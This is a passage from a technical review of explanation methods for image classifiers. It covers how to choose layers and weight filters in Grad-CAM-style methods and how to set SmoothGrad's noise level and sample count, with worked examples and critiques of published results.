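The absolute figures are also hard to compare across experiments. Grad-CAM++ with multiplication averages 0.63 over the four networks in the comparison of combination rules, but the corresponding average in the main table is 0.38. The smaller sample of 100 images can hardly explain such a large gap, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way.

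With RefineCAM, the user chooses a list of layers instead of a single layer. The length of the list matters because neighbouring layers often give nearly the same map. Adding a second copy of a map in effect squares it, which darkens every pixel below 1 and gives that depth more influence on the result. A list with one layer per stage is therefore sensible.

### Winsor-CAM

*Winsor-CAM* (2025) also combines Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers, but it uses a weighted sum. To stop a few layers from dominating, it caps extreme importance values at a percentile set by the user (winsorization). Unlike the RefineCAM study, the paper compares its results with those from the last layer. The table gives the results for correctly classified images. IoU measures the map's overlap with the object's outline.

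| Network | IoU, combined / last layer | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.293 / 0.081 | 0.928 / 0.734 | 0.664 / 0.360 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.367 / 0.313 | 0.815 / 0.768 | 0.433 / 0.461 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.339 / 0.318 | 0.626 / 0.567 | 0.374 / 0.270 |
| VGG16 | 0.264 / 0.265 | 0.776 / 0.610 | 0.432 / 0.349 |

The combined map does better than the last-layer map on insertion for all four networks and on overlap for three. The last-layer map does better on deletion for three. This may be because the last-layer map highlights the few pixels the network relies on most, while the combined map covers more of the object. The better choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. A plain average over the layers came last on deletion for every network, so including the shallow layers unweighted seems to be a poor way to avoid choosing a layer.

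The overlap for the last layer of ResNet50 is 0.081, much lower than the 0.27 to 0.32 of the other networks. This may be due to something specific to ResNets. In these networks, a shortcut adds the input of each block to the output of its last convolution, so "the last convolutional layer" can mean the activations before or after the addition. The classifier receives only the activations after the addition and the ReLU that follows it. Selecting the last convolution by name in the code gives the activations before the addition, which lack the shortcut's contribution.

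### Layers in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers, called a token. To apply a CAM method, the user arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each position in the list as a filter.

The standard vision transformer doesn't have the resolution trade-off. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and every layer has the same 14 × 14 grid. Choosing an earlier layer therefore reduces class evidence without adding detail.

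Grad-CAM can produce an all-zero map at the last layer of a vision transformer. Many of these models classify the image from one additional token, the class token, and do not use the patch tokens after the final block. The derivative of the score with respect to those patch tokens is therefore exactly zero. The deepest layer that works is the input to the final attention step, because the class token still collects information from the patches in that step.

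Swin transformers are more like convolutional networks. Swin-Tiny starts with patches of 4 × 4 pixels, merges them in stages from a 56 × 56 grid to 7 × 7, and averages over all positions at the end. The trade-off between detail and class evidence therefore applies again, but remedies developed for convolutional networks may not carry over. RefineCAM, for example, worsened results on Swin-Tiny, where only ScoreCAM improved. ScoreCAM doesn't use gradients to weight the filters, which suggests that the gradients at some layers of the transformer, rather than the activations, make poor weights, though one network isn't enough to be sure.

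LRP needs no target layer because it passes relevance through all layers, but the user has to choose propagation rules instead. *Playing the network backward* found that two forms of LRP scored highest in the pointing game on ViT-B/16 with attributions pooled to 16 × 16-pixel squares. One of them was AttnLRP, a version made for attention layers.

### A procedure for a new architecture

No layer is best for all networks, but a few checks narrow the choice down quickly.

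1. **List the candidates.** Take the output of each stage, after any shortcut and activation function. In a standard vision transformer, take the inputs to the last few attention steps. Write down the cell width for each.
2. **Rule out layers that are too coarse.** Compare the cell width with the smallest detail the explanation has to show. A layer with 32-pixel cells can't outline a lesion 10 pixels across.
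3. **Look for empty or class-independent maps.** Compute maps for two different classes on images that contain both. A blank map points to zero gradients, and two nearly identical maps mean that the layer doesn't separate the classes.
4. **Run the grid test.** Use a few hundred 2 × 2 grids and compare the candidates with each other and with the chance level of 0.25. If the network accepts only one image size, shrink the four images and keep those it still classifies confidently.
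5. **Test faithfulness at equal resolution.** Average the finer maps down to the grid of the coarsest candidate, then compare ROAD or deletion scores. A difference that disappears after pooling came from resolution.
6. **Take the deepest layer that passes.** If its cells are too wide for the task, try LayerCAM one stage earlier, then a product of maps, and repeat steps 4 and 5 with last-layer Grad-CAM as the reference.
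7. **Confirm the choice on new images** and report the exact layer, including whether the activations come from before or after the shortcut.

The grid test takes priority over visual inspection in this list because a map that follows the edges in a photograph looks convincing whatever class it is meant to explain. However, the grid test can show only that a map points to the right image, not that it picks out the right pixels within that image, so step 5 is also needed.

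Changing the layer later means repeating the checks for any setting that depends on it. The filter weights are the most obvious example. CASE, a method that selects filters specific to one class, separated classes less consistently when its developers moved it to another layer of a DenseNet.

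## Choosing and weighting the filters

The last convolutional layer of a classifier has hundreds or thousands of filters, for example 512 in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. Many respond to backgrounds, textures or classes other than the one the user wants to explain. To deal with this, an attribution method can keep only some of the filters or give each one a weight, and both choices are defining settings.

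### Keeping the k most active filters

Balu, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *A Forward-Backward Approach for Visualizing Information Flow in Deep Networks*, proposed a method with an explicit cut-off. Like DeconvNet, it sends a signal back from the class to the pixels, but it also uses the activations from the forward pass to filter that signal:

1. Run the image through the network and store all activations.
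2. Start the backward signal at the output. Give the predicted class the highest of the image's logits and every other class the lowest.
3. At each fully connected layer, apply a ReLU, subtract the biases and multiply by the transposed weights.
4. Multiply each entry of the backward signal by the forward activation at the same place. Keep the entry if the product exceeds a threshold τ, and set it to zero otherwise.
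5. At the top convolutional layer, add up the backward signal of each filter and keep only the k filters with the highest totals.
6. Continue to the pixels, flipping the filters at each convolution and copying values back across each pooling window.

Balu and colleagues tried the method on VGG-16. When k was about 10% of the filters, the maps lost many important features, and when it was close to 100%, they were too noisy. With all filters and no threshold, the output was close to DeconvNet's. For their published examples, they used the top 50% of filters and a threshold of 10, and they saw less noise than with guided backpropagation.

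They judged all of this by eye, so 50% is just a value that looked good on some example images. The comparison with guided backpropagation adds little evidence, since that method fails the parameter-randomization test. The threshold is also specific to the network. If another network's forward and backward values are both half as large, their products are a quarter as large, and a threshold of 10 removes far more of the signal.

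Balu and colleagues name two open problems. The user has to choose k well to get a good map, and the filters that contribute to one class may be similarly active for another.

### How the cut-off can move the peak

A small example shows how much can depend on k. Suppose a layer has three filters with the activation maps

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

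and that their weights for the class are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.5. The table shows the weighted sum when the user keeps one, two or three filters in order of weight.

| Filters kept | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Top left |
| 1 and 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | Top right |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −1 | 0 | Top left |

The third filter moves the peak back because it is evidence against the class. Ranking filters by signed weight puts such filters last, so a cut-off removes them first.

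The map also depends on how the filters are ranked. The three filters have total activations of 5, 6 and 6, so keeping the top two by total activation drops filter 1, which has the highest weight. The weighted sum of the other two is 1 at the top right, −1 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere, so the top left disappears from the map.

Balu and colleagues sum the backward signal, which already depends on the class. Ranking filters by total forward activation would select the same filters for every class.

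### Weights instead of a cut-off

Grad-CAM keeps every filter, so the user no longer has to choose how many to keep (k). A filter that hardly affects the class gets a weight near zero. The user still has to choose how to compute the weights, and the table lists common ways to do so, drawing partly on the overview by Omae and Takahashi.

| Method | Weight of a filter | What remains to choose |
|---|---|---|
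| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | How to pool the gradients and treat negative ones |
| XGrad-CAM | Sum of gradient times activation | Treatment of negative values |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients | Which function of the logit to differentiate |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when other values replace the filter's map | Replacement by zero or by the average |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image masked with the filter's map, minus the score of a reference image | Reference image and scaling of the mask |
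| Eigen-CAM | Share in the main pattern common to all the maps | Nothing about the class, which it ignores |

The formula for Grad-CAM++ looks more refined than Grad-CAM's. As written out in *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023), it is

$$\alpha_k^c=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 S_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 S_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}+\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv}\dfrac{\partial^3 S_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}.$$

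If only linear layers and ReLUs follow the chosen layer, the second and third derivatives of the logit are zero, and the fraction becomes 0/0. Taking the exponential of the logit as the score avoids this. With $g_{ij}$ for the gradient of the logit, the fraction then simplifies to

$$a_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+g_{ij}\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv}}.$$

When the product in the denominator is small, this is about ½ at every position, so the weight is proportional to the sum of the positive gradients. Lerma and Lucas likewise find, in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022), that the two methods are very nearly the same, and they criticise the original formula as numerically unstable.

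In the original paper, *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) tested a version of the method that also used negative gradients. It did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs, even though it still had the higher derivatives. This also suggests that the advantage of Grad-CAM++ comes from discarding the negative gradients.

Discarding negative gradients can change the map a lot. Suppose filter 3 in the example has gradients of 1, −1, −1 and −1 at its four positions, which average −0.5, while the gradients of the other two filters are all positive. Setting the negative gradients to zero raises filter 3's weight to 0.25, so it now counts for the class instead of against it. The top right then scores 3.1 and the top left 2.4, which moves the peak to the top right.

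Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM measure the effect of each filter directly instead of using gradients. This takes one run of the network per filter, or 2,048 runs for a single map of ResNet-50's last layer. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, give the Score-CAM weight as

$$\alpha_k^c=S_c(x\odot H_k)-S_c(x_b),$$

where $H_k$ is the filter's activation map enlarged to the size of the image and $x_b$ is the reference image, which is all zeros by default. Changing the reference adds the same number to every weight. This may seem harmless, but it adds a multiple of the sum of all activation maps to the result. In the example with the original weights, adding 0.3 to each weight raises the top left to 3.6 and the top right to 3.7, so the peak moves again. A user of Score-CAM therefore has a baseline to choose, much as in IG.

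### What Grad-CAM's own tests support

Selvaraju and colleagues compared several variants of their formula on ImageNet's validation images, using VGG-16. To locate an object, they kept the part of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

| Variant | Localization error (%) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM as published | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19 |
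| Maximum gradient instead of the average | 59.96 |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at the ReLUs | 59.14 |
| DeconvNet's rule at the ReLUs | 83.95 |

This test also counts a wrong class prediction as an error. VGG-16 misclassified about 30% of the images, so the error would have been about 30% even with perfect maps.

The final ReLU appears to matter a great deal, but part of the effect may come from how the maps were scaled. A cut at 15% of the maximum excludes negative scores even without the ReLU. Removing the ReLU changes the result only if the user rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 before the cut. In the example with all three filters, the raw scores are 2.4, 1.6, −1 and 0, and the cut keeps the two upper cells. After rescaling, the scores are 1, 0.76, 0 and 0.29, so the cut also keeps the bottom right cell, which had no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues explain the effect by saying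 that negative scores indicate confusion with other classes in the image.

Absolute gradients had the lowest error, yet Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signed ones. They found that absolute values made the maps look slightly worse, and noted that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly measures whether a map separates classes. With absolute values, a filter that lowers the cat score adds to the cat map as much as one that raises it. Likewise, the guided rule reduced the error by half a point but made the maps for different classes harder to tell apart.

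DeconvNet's rule raised the error by 24 points. It ignores whether a unit was active on the forward pass, so the weights no longer reflect each filter's effect on this image.

### Filters shared between classes

None of these weighting schemes solves the second problem that Balu and colleagues named, which is that a filter can have equally high weights for the target class and a similar class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) devised a test for this in *CASE*. For each image, they compute one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable, take the top 5% of pixels in each, and measure the share of pixels the two sets have in common. A method passes if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows that the median overlap is below 50%.

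Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. The Grad-CAM maps for the two species on the same photograph are nearly identical and mostly cover the body, although the birds differ mainly in their wings. Their remedy, Finer-CAM, subtracts the weights for a similar class d:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

The method adds two settings, the comparison strength γ (0.6 by default) and the number of most similar classes over which it averages the result (three).

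CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, has no strength to set. It looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the target on validation data, and averages their gradients with respect to the activations. With g for the target's gradient and v for this average, it then removes the part of g that points in the direction of v:

$$g_{\mathrm{CASE}}=g-\frac{g\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

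Finally, it multiplies the remainder by the activations, adds up the results across filters and applies a ReLU. To compare the two methods, suppose one filter responds to a blue body and another to the wings, and the only other class is the grandala.

| | Body | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the grosbeak | 3 | 1 |
| Weights for the grandala | 3 | −1 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
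| Finer-CAM, γ = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| CASE | 0.6 | 1.8 |

With Finer-CAM, the user's choice of γ determines which part of the bird gets the higher weight. The wings get a higher weight than the body only when γ exceeds 0.5.

CASE can remove evidence that separates two classes perfectly. If the gradients of the two classes are exact opposites, each lies entirely in the direction that CASE removes, so nothing is left. Williamson and colleagues found no nearly empty results among 4,774 maps, but all of these maps came from networks with many classes. In a two-class task, such as tumour or no tumour, the gradients of the two logits can easily be close to opposite, so a user should check for this before relying on CASE.

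### Results for CASE and Finer-CAM

Williamson and colleagues compared CASE with five other methods on four networks trained on ImageNet. Each cell in the table gives the overlap test result, then the mean drop in class probability after removing the top 5% of pixels. A larger drop suggests a more faithful map.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass, 0.21 | pass, 0.12 | pass, 0.14 | pass, 0.13 |
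| Score-CAM | pass, 0.21 | pass, 0.12 | pass, 0.13 | fail, 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass, 0.19 | pass, 0.12 | fail, 0.14 | pass, 0.10 |
| LayerCAM | pass, 0.17 | pass, 0.12 | fail, 0.14 | fail, 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | fail, 0.19 | pass, 0.11 | fail, 0.14 | fail, 0.13 |
| Ablation-CAM | fail, 0.17 | pass, 0.11 | fail, 0.13 | fail, 0.14 |

CASE was the only method to pass on all four networks. This is partly because it is designed to remove what the target class shares with classes the network confuses with it, and the second most probable class is often one of these. A random map would also pass, with an overlap of about 5%. When the two most probable classes are both breeds of dog, the network may use the same region for both, and a high overlap would then be correct.

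For this reason, the falls in probability are a useful second check. CASE was about as good as the others on three networks, but LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better on VGG. (The text of *CASE* also says this of Grad-CAM++, but its table shows a smaller fall for that method.) Williamson and colleagues suggest that the evidence that distinguishes a class doesn't always contribute most to its probability.

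Williamson and colleagues also tested a second layer of DenseNet-201, the normalization layer just before the classifier. Only CASE and Score-CAM passed there, although all six methods had passed at the last convolution. The team attributes the difference to sparsity, because fewer than 20 filters per class were active at the last convolution, compared with about 1,050 at the normalization layer.

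The architecture suggests a simpler explanation. Each convolution in DenseNet-201's last block adds only 32 activation maps to a stack, and the classifier receives the whole stack of 1,920. Having fewer than 20 of 32 filters active is not clearly sparser than having 1,050 of 1,920 active. The last convolution produces only a sixtieth of the maps that the classifier uses, so the distinctness of its maps is weak evidence that it is the better layer.

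The number of contrast classes, the new setting in CASE, mattered little. Williamson and colleagues used 3 and also tried 1, 5 and 10, with no consistent effect on the overlap or the fall in probability. The choice of classes may matter more, but they always used the most confused ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM by masking the top 5% of pixels and measuring how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. Adding Finer-CAM's class comparison to Grad-CAM raised this difference from 0.174 to 0.192 on a dataset of 525 bird species and from 0.055 to 0.060 on a dataset of car models. The ordinary deletion score stayed almost the same, so the gain is small and appears mainly on a measure that rewards contrast with a similar class.

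A user who wants such a contrast can first try differentiating the probability instead of the logit, which adds no settings. Finer-CAM is more useful when the network is nearly certain or when the user wants to compare the target with one particular class.

### Setting the cut-off for each image

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate number of filters to keep for each image. Its method, ADAPT-CAM, ranks the filters by contribution, plots the running total, and keeps the filters up to the knee of the curve. The knee is the rank K at which the curve is farthest from a straight line between its ends. If five filters contribute 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4% of the total, the knee is at the second filter, so the method keeps the first two.

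The method does not drop the filters after the knee. It multiplies the contribution of the filter at rank r by

$$m_r=\exp\Big(-\frac{r-1}{K}\Big),$$

which is 1, 0.61, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14 for the five filters. On 200 ImageNet images, the knee came on average at 5.6% of the filters in DenseNet-121 and 10.7% in ResNet-50. In ResNet-50 it varied a lot between images, with a mean of 219 filters and a standard deviation of 76, so no single k suits them all.

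Sahar and colleagues compared three kinds of selection on DenseNet-121 with 250 images, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

| Selection | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.636 | 16.2% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.134 | 0.645 | 13.2% |
| Gradual decline | 0.106 | 0.674 | 10.9% |

This comparison is better evidence for selecting filters than the visual impressions of Balu and colleagues, and it favours a gradual decline over a hard cut-off. But it doesn't include a gradual decline with the same K for every image, so it can't show that adapting K to the image helps. Some settings also remain fixed, including the shape of the decline and the final smoothing (σ = 0.5). Because no weight is negative, the map can't show evidence against the class.

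Sahar and colleagues' results for transformers need checking. They say they used the patch tokens after the final block of ViT-B/16. These tokens have a gradient of zero in the standard model, so the researchers must have used a different layer or a variant that averages the patch tokens.

### Removing redundant filters

Filters with high weights can still duplicate one another. Venturelli, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection*, look for a subset of important filters with dissimilar activation maps. They discard filters with negative weights and then, in effect, choose the set F that maximises

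$$\beta\sum_{p\in F}h_p-(1-\beta)\sum_{\{p,q\}\subset F}J_{pq},$$

where $h_p$ is the filter's weight divided by the largest weight and $J_{pq}$ is the cosine similarity of two activation maps. The optimisation can run on a quantum annealer, a machine built for problems of this kind. Venturelli and colleagues simulated one for layers of up to 32 filters and used an ordinary algorithm for the full 512 filters of ResNet-18.

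This replaces k with β, which is no easier to set. The network with 16 filters used β = 0.7. On the full ResNet-18, the same value gave an Average Drop of 18.4%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary Grad-CAM. Raising β to 0.99 reduced the Average Drop to 6.3%.

The formula helps explain why β has to rise with the number of filters. Take a filter with an importance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.5 to every filter already in the set. With β = 0.7, adding it raises the formula's value by 0.35 and lowers it by 0.15 for each filter already in the set, so adding it helps only if the set has no more than two filters. With β = 0.99, the limit is about 99. Venturelli and colleagues also cite the greater similarity of the full network's activation maps and the possibility that the algorithm missed the best set.

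As β approaches 1, the method keeps every filter with a positive weight. The best result on the full network therefore used almost no selection, and it still didn't beat Grad-CAM. The subset may be useful for inspecting individual filters, but these results give no reason to prefer it for an attribution map.

A classifier can often work without most of its filters. According to *ChannelExplorer* (2025), removing the 74% of filters that distinguished classes least did not reduce the accuracy of Inception V3 on ImageNet. But if the network doesn't use a filter, the filter's gradient should be close to zero, so Grad-CAM gives it almost no weight even without a cut-off.

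### Testing a selection rule

Grad-CAM with all filters and signed weights is a sensible starting point, since it needs no k and keeps the evidence against the class. A user who finds its maps too noisy can test whether selection helps:

1. Rank the filters by the absolute value of weight times total activation, so that strong evidence against the class stays in.
2. Compute maps with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the filters, and add a gradual decline as an alternative to the hard cut-off.
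3. Score them with ROAD on a pilot sample, alongside maps from random subsets of the same sizes. If the ranked filters don't beat the random ones, the ranking is of no use.
4. Count how often the peak moves from one percentage to the next. Frequent moves mean that k, and not the network, decides what the reader sees.

With a contrastive method such as CASE or Finer-CAM, the user should also name the comparison classes and show the ordinary map next to the contrastive one. A map that explains why the network chose grosbeak over grandala can leave out the bird's body, even if the body is the main reason both species scored highly.

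## Choosing the noise level and number of samples in SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad has two settings of its own, the standard deviation σ of the noise and the number n of noisy copies. The noise level is a defining setting because it determines how wide a neighbourhood of the image the average covers, while the number of copies is a numerical setting. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) makes the same distinction, using different symbols for the average over all possible noise and the average over a finite sample.

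### A worked example

Take the function f(x) = min(x, 1) from the first section at x = 1.2, just past the bend, where the gradient is 0. The exact SmoothGrad value p is again the probability that a noisy copy lands below 1, and an average over n copies has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Noise σ | Exact value p | Error, 50 copies | Error, 800 copies | Copies for an error of 0.02 |
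|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.052 | 0.013 | 334 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 533 |

Sixteen times as many copies cut the error to a quarter, and more noise calls for more copies.

The choice of σ can change which input ranks highest. For example, take the function min(x₁, 1) + 0.2x₂ at x₁ = 1.2. The second input has the higher exact SmoothGrad score at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, but the first has the higher score at σ = 0.4.

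### When to stop adding samples

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, but they judged this by eye, at 10% noise. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example at 20% noise that settles at around 50 to 70 copies. Pixel scores can keep changing after the picture looks stable, as Bansal and colleagues found when they went from 50 to 800 copies.

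Splitting the copies into two halves gives a more reliable check:

1. Fix σ and choose a tolerance.
2. Average the gradients of each half separately and compare the two maps, with their signs.
3. Take half the root-mean-square difference between the maps as an estimate of the typical error of the full average.
4. Double n until this error is below the tolerance.

In the example with σ = 0.2 and 800 copies, two halves of 400 typically differ by 0.026, and half of that is the 0.013 in the table.

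A user who prefers correlations can predict how many copies are needed. If the halves of a run with n copies correlate at r, then reaching a correlation of r* takes about

$$n^* = n\cdot\frac{r^*}{1-r^*}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}$$

copies. With 50 copies and r = 0.5, a target of 0.9 requires 450.

The two halves should be compared before taking absolute values. This step turns leftover noise into positive scores, so both halves would show the same false background.

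*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the question of whether the SmoothGrad average converges. It does for the logit of a ReLU network, because the gradient takes only finitely many values and the law of large numbers applies.

### Where the usual noise level comes from

The advice to use 10–20% noise is based on little evidence. Smilkov and colleagues' ImageNet comparison covers five photographs of gazelles, all with one network, Inception v3. They chose the range by eye because they considered quantitative evaluation of maps an unsolved problem. They also used 50 copies at every noise level. Since sampling error grows with σ, some of the speckle at high noise levels may have come from using too few copies.

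The noise level is σ as a percentage of the range of pixel values, which is easy to get wrong in code. Zhou and colleagues give the range of preprocessed ImageNet images as −2.12 to 2.64, so a noise level of 15% means σ = 0.71. A user who sets σ to 0.15 instead gets a noise level of only 3%.

Later papers use widely different settings. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5–20% noise and about 50 copies, based on example maps and the original advice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses σ = 0.1 and 20 copies. *A Digital Twin Simulator of a Pastillation Process* (2025), which explains a network that estimates temperature and flow rate from images, uses σ = 0.001. If its pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a hundredth of the lowest value Smilkov and colleagues recommend, and the result may be almost the same as a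 plain gradient.

### Signed, absolute and squared gradients

Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute or squared gradients instead of the signed ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists SquareGrad, which uses squared gradients, alongside the variance-based VarGrad. The table compares pixel A, which has a derivative of 0.5 in every noisy copy, with pixel B, which has a derivative of +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half.

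| Average | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Absolute | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared | 0.25 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 1 |

The signed average keeps effects that have the same sign across the neighbourhood. The other three can also give high scores to pixels whose effect keeps changing sign. VarGrad measures only how much the effect varies, so it would give 0 to every pixel of a linear model, however large the pixel's weight.

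The signed average also has a clear meaning that the absolute one lacks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that it is the exact gradient of a smoothed model,

$$\tilde f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+g)\big],\qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

whereas the average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

"Absolute SmoothGrad" is ambiguous because it can mean taking absolute values before or after averaging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes them before, and *A Digital Twin Simulator of a Pastillation Process* takes them after. Pixel B gets 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Alber compared absolute and squared versions over a range of noise levels and found that both the version and the noise level substantially affected the maps.

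### What smoothing gains and loses

A signed SmoothGrad map explains the smoothed model exactly but the original network only approximately. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) therefore groups SmoothGrad with methods that replace the network with a smoother one to get better-looking maps.

The function min(x, 1) illustrates this loss of detail. Its gradient is 1 at x = 0.8 and 0 at x = 1.2. With σ = 0.1, the SmoothGrad values at these points are 0.98 and 0.02, which still clearly indicate which side of the bend the input is on. With σ = 0.4, they are 0.69 and 0.31, and both approach 0.5 as σ grows further.

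Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study what the user gets in return. Their stability error measures how much a map changes when one training image changes and the network is trained again. Their fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient. They prove the upper bounds

$$\text{stability error}\le U\Big(\frac{K}{\sigma}\Big)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}},\qquad \text{fidelity error}\le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}.$$

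U is the corresponding bound for the plain gradient, and m is the number of input values. K and Λ depend on the network's weights, β depends on the smoothness of the training loss, and c depends on the learning rate. If βc = 1, doubling σ lowers the first bound by 29% and doubles the second.

A user can't choose σ from these bounds, because the actual errors may be far below them. The second bound also can't hold for ReLU networks in the worst case. Just above the bend in min(x, 1), the gradient is 0 but the SmoothGrad value is close to 0.5, no matter how small σ is.

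Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps of the same test images. As the noise level σ increased, the two networks' maps became closer to each other but further from the unsmoothed maps. Part of the fall in distance between the networks may occur only because averaging cancels gradients of opposite sign, which shrinks both maps.

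Two other measures depend less on the size of the scores. At 15% noise and 100 copies, the mean SSIM between the two networks' gradient maps rose from 0.16 to 0.23. The intersection over union of their top 500 pixels rose from 0.06 to 0.12, so the networks shared about 109 of these pixels instead of 57, but most still differed.

Ye and Farnia conclude that the right σ depends on the purpose. Little noise is better for debugging a misclassification, which requires knowing what this particular network did, while more noise is better for using a network to discover patterns in the data, because the results should be reproducible with another training run.

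They use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the plain gradient, which differs from faithfulness. In a flat region, such as at x = 1.2, moving away from the plain gradient can improve the attribution.

### Noise that adapts to each pixel

Zhou and colleagues object that SmoothGrad evaluates the network on images with impossible pixel values. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise, 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. Adding more noisy copies doesn't help, because they have the same problem.

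Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level. Let $d_i$ be the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range. Then

$$\sigma_i=\frac{d_i}{\sqrt2\,\mathrm{erfinv}\big(\frac{1+c}{2}\big)},$$

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function and c is a confidence level, set to 0.95. This makes $\sigma_i$ equal to $d_i/2.24$. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 gets σ = 0.22, a dark one at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a black one gets no noise at all. The formula is slightly stricter than its label suggests, since it keeps at least 97.5% of the values in range instead of 95%.

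AdaptGrad adds no noise to black or white pixels, so it should have little effect on MNIST, where most pixels are exactly black. This fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who measured how much the maps depend on a constant shift of all the images and got 0.3483 for the plain gradient, 0.3480 for AdaptGrad and 0.3625 for SmoothGrad.

On ImageNet, AdaptGrad produced sparser maps than SmoothGrad. For VGG16, its sparseness score was 0.561, against 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. However, sparseness doesn't measure faithfulness. AdaptGrad also uses less noise on average. If pixel values were spread evenly over their range, its average σ would be 11% of that range, against the 20% used for SmoothGrad. A comparison with SmoothGrad at 11% would show whether adapting the noise to each pixel has any benefit beyond reducing it.

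AdaptGrad replaces one constant with another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that c is still an "empirical" choice.

### Choosing the noise level from the network's response

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) try to derive σ from theory in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They break the network's output down into slow and fast variations as a pixel's value changes, not patterns across the image.

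A sine wave shows the idea. The derivative of sin(kx) is k cos(kx), so taking the gradient amplifies fast variations, which have a large k. Averaging over noise multiplies the result by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which suppresses them. The combined factor,

$$k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2},$$

is largest at k = 1/σ. Each noise level therefore emphasises a different band of variations, which helps explain why maps with different σ can disagree. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the ranking of pixels by squared gradients can reverse as σ changes.

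One rule for choosing σ looks for the band that best matches the network's own variations. It sums the scores of the squared-gradient map, multiplies the total by $\sigma^{5/2}$, and selects the σ that gives the highest product. The rule can set σ for a dataset, an image or a single pixel, and it has no constant to tune by hand.

The derivation seems to have a gap, however. It assumes that averaging *squared* gradients suppresses fast variations too. For the sine wave, the average of the squared gradients is

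$$\frac{k^2}{2}\Big(1+\cos(2kx)\,e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which levels off at $k^2/2$ instead of falling to zero. Multiplied by $\sigma^{5/2}$, it grows without limit, so there is no best σ. A peak in a real network would have to come from something else, such as a weaker response to very noisy images. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the rule can improve pixel-removal scores, so it may still be useful as a heuristic.

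They also propose SpectralLens, which combines maps from different noise levels. The user then has to decide how to weight the levels.

### Changing or avoiding the sampling

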